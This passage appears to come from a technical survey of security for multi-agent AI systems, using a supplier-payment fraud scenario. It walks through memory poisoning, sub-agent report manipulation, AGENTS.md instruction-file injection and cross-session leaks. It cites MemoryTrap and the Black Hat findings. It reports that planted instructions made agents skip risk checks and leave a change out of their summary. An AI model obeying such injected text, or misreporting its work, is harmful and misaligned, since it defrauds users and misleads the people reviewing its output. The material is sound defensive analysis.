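In Muruaga's basic case, an attacker controls one agent in the chain. If the attacker controls several, each agent still has only its own scope, but the attacker has their combined scope.

What an attacker gains by taking over a second agent depends on how the two agents are related. An attacker who controls the orchestrator gains no new permissions by also taking over the invoice reader, because the reader's scope lies inside the orchestrator's. But two sub-agents of the same parent can do more harm together than either could alone. If one can read contracts and the other can send email, an attacker who controls both can leak a contract. The shared session history lets Muruaga's system block this if the list of forbidden pairs includes this combination, but not if the agents work in separate sessions, because each session has its own history.

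All of this assumes that the gateway is safe. An attacker who controls it or has the key that signs the scopes can grant any permission.

### Revocation during a task

Suppose an employee notices the fraudulent email while the agents are still working. The company wants to cancel the agents' permissions immediately, including those that sub-agents have passed on.

APC's permissions expire, but its rules don't provide for cancelling them during a task. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives each delegation a start and end time but also lets its issuer revoke it early. In the scheme by South and colleagues, a delegation token can include an address where services can check whether the token is still valid. Tomašev and colleagues want monitoring software to cancel every active token along the chain when an agent behaves suspiciously.

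A cancellation helps only if it reaches the payment service. A service can check a macaroon without contacting anyone else, but it will then keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires. With 15-minute tokens, the fraudster could have up to 15 more minutes. Checking for revocation before every payment closes that gap, but the company then has to decide whether to allow payments when the revocation service is down, and refusing them is safer.

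Revoking a token also has to revoke every token derived from it. If the company revokes the orchestrator's token but a sub-agent's copy still works, the attack can continue through the sub-agent. Stopping a task halfway can also leave records inconsistent, such as an invoice that one system shows as paid and another as open. If a transfer has already gone through, the company has to call the bank.

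### What the sub-agent sends back

An agent with narrow permissions can still pass false information to the agent that delegated the task. When the fraudster's email deceives the invoice reader, the reader can't pay anyone itself, but it reports the fraudster's account number to the orchestrator, which can. The proof covers the reader's own actions but not what the orchestrator does in response to its report.

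This is another confused deputy problem, with the reader sub-agent in the position of the outsider. The reader can trigger any action the orchestrator is willing to take based on its replies. Narrowing the reader's permissions further wouldn't help, since it needs only the ability to reply.

Tomašev and colleagues list this threat as an agent that returns subtly corrupted data. They propose that each agent check the work of the agents below it and sign a statement about the result. The signature would show the orchestrator which agent vouched for the account number, but a reader that took the email as genuine would still sign. They also suggest having several agents do a task and accepting the majority's answer. That could catch a random mistake, but not one caused by the email, because every agent would read the same email.

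Muruaga's rule is that a message from a sub-agent is data and never authorisation. If the reader reports that "the employee has approved payment to the new account", the gateway ignores the claim and looks for an approval token. A report therefore can't create permissions, but it can still lead the orchestrator to use permissions it already has. None of the categories Muruaga lists for his 99 scenarios covers a misleading report.

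#### Replies with fixed fields

A developer can restrict a sub-agent's report much as FIDES restricts the answers of its quarantined model. The harness accepts only reports that fit a form with set fields. The choice of fields determines how much protection this gives.

| Reply the orchestrator accepts | What the false email can still cause | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | New commands, false explanations, a false account number | Nothing |
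| Supplier's name, amount, due date and account number | A payment to the fraudster | Explanations and warnings that don't fit a field |
| Supplier chosen from the register, amount and due date | A wrong amount or date, or payment to the wrong registered supplier | Automatic handling of new suppliers and new accounts |
| "Invoice" or "not an invoice" | An email counted as an invoice | The details, which must come from another system |

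The second row is less safe than it looks, because an eight-digit account number carries only about 27 bits of information but is all the fraudster needs. The harness can check that the field contains eight digits, but the fraudster's account number will also pass that check.

In the third row, the account number comes from the register, but the amount still needs its own check against a purchase order.

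Forms can also remove useful information. A careful reader might have noticed that the supplier's writing style had changed, but a form without room for comments would discard that warning. A free-text "notes" field would let the warning through, along with anything the attacker wanted to say. One solution is a "suspicious" checkbox that sends the original email to a person. The fraudster gains little by getting the reader to tick it, beyond perhaps wasting that person's time.

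#### Treating the reply as data

A harness can also mark every reply as a tool result rather than a user message, and tell the orchestrator not to follow instructions in it. This is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but it is a weak defense because, as Ye and colleagues found, models seem to identify the speaker more by a text's style than by its label.

A stronger method tracks the account number with a label outside the model, as MemLineage and CaMeL do. The label has to stay with the number when it passes between agents, and the harness should attach it, because a deceived sub-agent could leave it out. If the harness can't identify which parts of a report came from the email, it has to mark the whole report as external.

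Cases where the orchestrator needs an explanation are difficult. If the employee asks what a supplier is complaining about, a form with four fields can't convey the answer, so the orchestrator has to read free text that an outsider influenced. Before the orchestrator reads the report, the harness could remove its permission to make payments, narrowing the parent's scope as well as the sub-agent's. A request that requires both reading the report and making a payment, such as "find out what they're unhappy about and refund them if they're right", would then stop at the refund until the employee approved it.

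Alternatively, the harness could deliver the report straight to the employee and keep it out of the orchestrator's context. The report then can't mislead the orchestrator, but the employee has to read it and decide what to do next.

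## How memory, tools and delegation affect one another

A sound control on memory, tools or delegation can fail because of a gap in the controls on another. For example, a company might require an invoice reader to report to the orchestrator through a form with only three fields. If both agents use the same notes, the reader can bypass the form by saving the fraudster's account number there, and the orchestrator can retrieve it the next day.

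### A leak split across two sessions

Composition rules can stop an agent from reading a confidential file and sending something outside the company in the same session. But in Muruaga's system, APC, the gateway starts each session with an empty record, so an injected instruction could make the office assistant read a supplier's contract on Monday, save the prices as a note, and email them to a competitor on Tuesday.

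| Session | What happens | Action types in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The assistant reads the contract and saves a note | Read confidential, write |
| Tuesday | The harness loads the note, and the assistant sends an email | Send externally |

Neither Monday's nor Tuesday's record contains both actions in the forbidden pair. A rule against the longer sequence of reading, writing and sending also fails, because Tuesday's record doesn't include Monday's steps. Muruaga's design allows this case because his threat model assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions. Approvals in APC expire when the session ends, but saved data remains available afterward.

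Keeping one permanent record would close the gap, but after reading a single contract the assistant could never email an outsider again.

Labels stored with memory would be more selective. When the agent saves a note *m*, the harness could attach *h*(*m*), the set of action types used so far in that session. A later session that retrieves notes *m*₁ to *m*ₙ would then start with the record

*H* = *h*(*m*₁) ∪ … ∪ *h*(*m*ₙ)

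instead of an empty one. Tuesday's record would already contain "read confidential", so the gateway would refuse the email. Sessions that didn't retrieve the note could send email as usual.

MemLineage labels each memory with how far to trust it, but a contract from the company's own files may have the highest trust level. Preventing the leak also requires a confidentiality label, like the lists of permitted readers that Costa and colleagues use within a task.

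Even with the right labels, the combination would block some harmless emails and miss some harms. If the assistant read the contract and then saved a note that the supplier invoices on the fifth of the month, that harmless note would get the same label and block outgoing email whenever a session retrieved it. The assistant could also save the prices in a draft email or a shared file, so those would need labels too. Labels also wouldn't catch harms that don't require data to pass between sessions, such as an agent deleting a backup one day and the original the next.

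Muruaga didn't test such a combination and leaves tracking across sessions to future work. Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage on planted content, not leaked secrets. So neither set of results shows how many leaks the combination would stop or how much ordinary work it would block.

### Memory that changes the choice of tools

An agent's scope determines which tools it may use, but memory can influence which of them it picks. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Storage to Steering* with 36 tools from each of two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, including tools for searching the web, drafting emails and querying databases.

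The researchers made a copy of each tool that did the same job but was labelled "risky", and told the agent to prefer the safe version by default. In the first session, the agent received a message asking it to store a lasting preference for the risky copy. The researchers then cleared the conversation, kept the memory and gave the agent an ordinary task. In the basic test, the attack succeeded if the agent's first call was to the risky tool.

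The table gives the range of results across both frameworks and three models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Effect of the stored preference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the risky tool | 97.2–100% |
| It skipped or reordered the steps of a workflow | 52.8–69.4% |
| It chose risky tools across different kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| It still chose the risky tool many tasks later | 100% |
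| It went back to the risky tool after the user asked for safe ones | 100% |

With no stored preference, or with one for the safe tool, the rate was 0% in every test.

The workflow result matters most for payments. In one example, the safe procedure was to check the risk, verify the user, make the payment and log it. After storing a preference for a "fast flow", the agent made the payment without checking the risk or verifying the user.

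In the last row, the user's correction was only text in the conversation, and the stored preference stayed in memory. If an employee sees the office assistant using the wrong tool, telling it to stop may therefore not be enough, and the employee may have to delete the memory.

These high rates measure how reliably the agents followed a stored preference, not how easily a stranger could plant one. The agents stored the preference because a user message directly asked them to, whereas the supplier impersonator can only send email. The agents also chose the risky tool partly because their instructions told them to follow the user's stored preferences. The risky tools were labelled copies that did no real harm, so the tests don't show that an agent would use an obviously destructive tool.

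Xu and colleagues also tested more realistic conditions. When a model summarised the message before saving it, the summary kept the preference only 61–64% of the time, but every preference that was kept still worked. With 100 harmless entries added to the memory, the attack still succeeded 92–100% of the time.

As a defence, they stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences. With separation alone, the attack still succeeded 50–100% of the time. They then added an instruction that the developer's rules take priority:

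| Model | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 100% |

With Claude, the same instruction almost completely stopped the attack in one framework but failed more than half the time in the other. A company therefore can't rely on a written order of priority to keep an agent away from a dangerous tool.

Suppose the company gives its assistant a new payment tool that accepts only approved invoices, but keeps the old one, which can pay any account, for emergencies. The fraudster's email says that this supplier's invoices must go through the old tool for now. If the assistant saves that as a preference, it may choose the old tool, and the new tool's protection won't apply. Removing the old tool from the assistant's scope would prevent this, but a person would then have to handle emergency payments. The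 payment service could protect the order of steps by refusing any payment without a recorded risk check.

### Memory shared between projects and agents

Shared memory can carry an attack beyond the place where someone gave permission. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code and named the finding MemoryTrap. The version they tested kept a file of notes for each project and loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model is meant to give the most weight.

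The researchers had the agent set up an untrusted project. The agent offered to install the software packages the project needed, the user agreed, and the installation ran a malicious script. The script overwrote the notes of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting to add the attacker's text to every later prompt, and made memory switch back on if the user had turned it off.

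The user had approved one installation in one project, but the effect reached every project and survived a restart. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and gave no security warning.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, including any scripts that run as that user, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. The fix therefore gives the memories less authority, but Anthropic still allows scripts to change them on purpose.

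Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, because a malicious script with the user's permissions could steal files without touching the agent's memory. But poisoned notes can keep influencing the agent after the user removes the package, and the user then gets bad advice from a tool they trust. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, calls the change the right fix for the path they found, but asks how many other agents still trust their memory and settings in the same way.

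Cisco demonstrated MemoryTrap on only one user's machine, and its account includes no test of spread to other users or to sub-agents. The introduction to Help Net Security's interview with Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, describes MemoryTrap as having shown both kinds of spread, but Habler himself says only that this might happen.

The risk is still plausible wherever agents share a memory store. Habler points out that when one agent reads another's memory, it inherits trust as well as data, including any malicious content the other agent has picked up.

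Automatically saved notes can get around permissions that a gateway has narrowed. Suppose the invoice reader has only read permission, but the harness saves notes from what it reads. The reader makes no tool call to save the fraudster's account number, so the gateway has nothing to check. The next day, the orchestrator retrieves the number and uses its own permission to pay that account. The narrowing rule still holds, since the reader never gained a permission, but the rule doesn't cover information passed between agents through memory.

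The company could turn off automatic saving for any sub-agent that reads outside text, but the invoice reader would forget useful details such as each supplier's invoice layout. Giving the reader its own store would preserve those details and keep them away from the orchestrator. Habler recommends tracking where each memory came from, scanning data passed between agents and quickly quarantining anything corrupted. Scanning is probably the weakest of these against false bank details, because the filters that Dash and colleagues tested missed most attacks that looked like ordinary content.

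### Files that become instructions

An agent can also pass an attacker's text to a later stage through an ordinary file. Many coding agents read AGENTS.md, which describes a project's conventions, and treat it as trusted. If an earlier stage can write to that file, it can insert text from outside that a later stage reads as an instruction.

The security company Novee presented one such case at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, along with flaws in two other vendors' coding agents. Its researchers studied automated workflows in which an agent responds to bug reports that anyone can submit. They tested the vendors' own code repositories in their default configurations. The table is based on Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, and on Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026).

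| Agent | What went wrong | What an attacker could do | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Steps that each looked safe combined into a leak | Run code and steal credentials | Released several patches |
| Google's Gemini CLI | The harness didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had set | Steal credentials, and possibly tamper with software that others install | Changed what the agent trusts when it runs unattended |
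| OpenAI's Codex | One stage could write an instruction file that later stages trusted | Keep planted instructions in force from stage to stage | Separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted |

Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, counts three flaws in Claude Code and one in each of the others, and says the vendors had fixed them all before Novee published. It attributes the Codex flaw to a mistake in the condition that should have made the file read-only.

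Elad Meged, who did the research at Novee, told Help Net Security that prompt injection only delivered the attack, and that the real weakness was how the harness's decisions combined. One stage approves a command because it looks safe, and another publishes the command's output by default. Neither decision is wrong alone, but together they can publish a secret. The composition rules described earlier address the same problem for tool calls, but they help here only if the record includes the harness's own steps, such as publishing a result.

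Meged also found that fixing one path at a time helped him, because each of Anthropic's patches closed a specific hole and he could learn from it where the new boundary was. By the last round, he was recovering secrets through a channel that every earlier fix had left open. Novee builds automated tools for finding such flaws, so it benefits from the attention, but the vendors' responses support the findings. Google, for example, gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

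OpenAI's fix separated the stages in its own repository, but Underhill reports that the researchers warned other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

A malicious software package can also write the instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a package did this while Codex was preparing a project. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised package. The package could already run code, but the file also made the agent misreport its work, so a person who reviewed only the summary would miss the delay.

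In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) describes a more recent case, which is the closest to a real attack. In October, the company Forever Security reported finding an instruction file planted in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there.

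Limits on writing files would block several of these routes. Confining writes to the agent's workspace would have stopped MemoryTrap's script from writing to other projects' notes, provided the installation ran inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also calls for blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are, which would protect an instruction file in the workspace if the company counts it as a configuration file. A person would then have to make any changes to the agent's instructions.

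Neither limit stops an agent from reading a file that someone else has planted, so Marc David advises against starting an agent in any folder the user doesn't control.

The office assistant could have the same weakness without writing any code if one stage reads the mailbox and prepares a file of payment instructions for another stage to carry out. The file could contain the fraudster's account number, so the payment stage should take only invoice references from it.

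### Counting the exposure

It is tempting to combine the three areas into one number. Suppose the assistant and its two sub-agents can each use four tools (searching the mailbox, reading supplier files, sending email and making payments), and a false note stays in their shared memory for 90 days. Multiplying gives

4 tools × 90 days × 3 agents = 1,080 tool-agent-days.

This counts every combination of tool, day and agent in which the note could have an effect. By this measure, limiting memory to one day looks far better than limiting the tools or the agents, because the number of days, 90, is the largest factor.

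To see whether the number reflects actual harm, suppose the supplier sends a $4,200 invoice every week and the assistant reads the fraudster's email on the first payment day. A 90-day period then includes 13 payments. The last column assumes that nobody notices the fraud and that every payment goes to the fraudster while the note lasts, although a real supplier would soon complain about missing payments.

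| Limit | Calculation | Tool-agent-days | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 90 × 3 | 1,080 | $54,600 |
| Memory lasts one day | 4 × 1 × 3 | 12 | $4,200 |
| One tool, which makes payments | 1 × 90 × 3 | 270 | $54,600 |
| One agent, which can make payments | 4 × 90 × 1 | 360 | $54,600 |
| All three limits | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | $4,200 |
| Payments only to registered accounts | 4 × 90 × 3 | 1,080 | $0 |

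Removing three of the four tools doesn't reduce the loss if the payment tool remains. All three limits together bring the exposure down to 1 tool-agent-day, but the fraudster still gets $4,200 because that is when the assistant pays the invoice. The last row has the highest exposure but no loss, because the exposure count doesn't reflect what a tool accepts.

Weighting each tool by its blast radius would help somewhat. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry has a blast radius of 0.14 and an external email 0.78. A system with three agents and one tool has an exposure of 270 over 90 days, whichever tool it is. With the weights, that becomes about 38 for the calendar and 211 for email. The weights still wouldn't account for whether an attacker can choose the recipient of an email or the account for a payment.

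The multiplication also assumes that every agent has every tool. If the invoice reader can use only the mailbox and the files, the orchestrator can only send email, and a payment agent can only make payments, there are four pairings of tool and agent instead of 12. The exposure is then 360, with the same number of tools and agents.

A more serious problem is that the three factors aren't independent. A company that limits notes to one day might expect an exposure of 12. But if an agent has copied the account number into an instruction file that all three agents read, the exposure is 1,080 again, even after the note expires. Taking the note away from two agents achieves little if they can retrieve a copy from a shared store. The dependence can also help the company, because preventing the invoice reader from saving notes both shortens the life of a false claim and keeps it from other agents.

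A more reliable method is to start with a harmful action and trace every route to it. The fraudster's account number can reach the payment tool directly from the email, or through a saved note, a sub-agent's report or a file. Limiting memory to one day affects only the saved note. A payment tool that accepts only registered accounts blocks all four routes, as long as no agent can edit the register or use another payment tool. This restriction doesn't stop the assistant from emailing a contract to a competitor, so the company has to trace the routes to that action separately.
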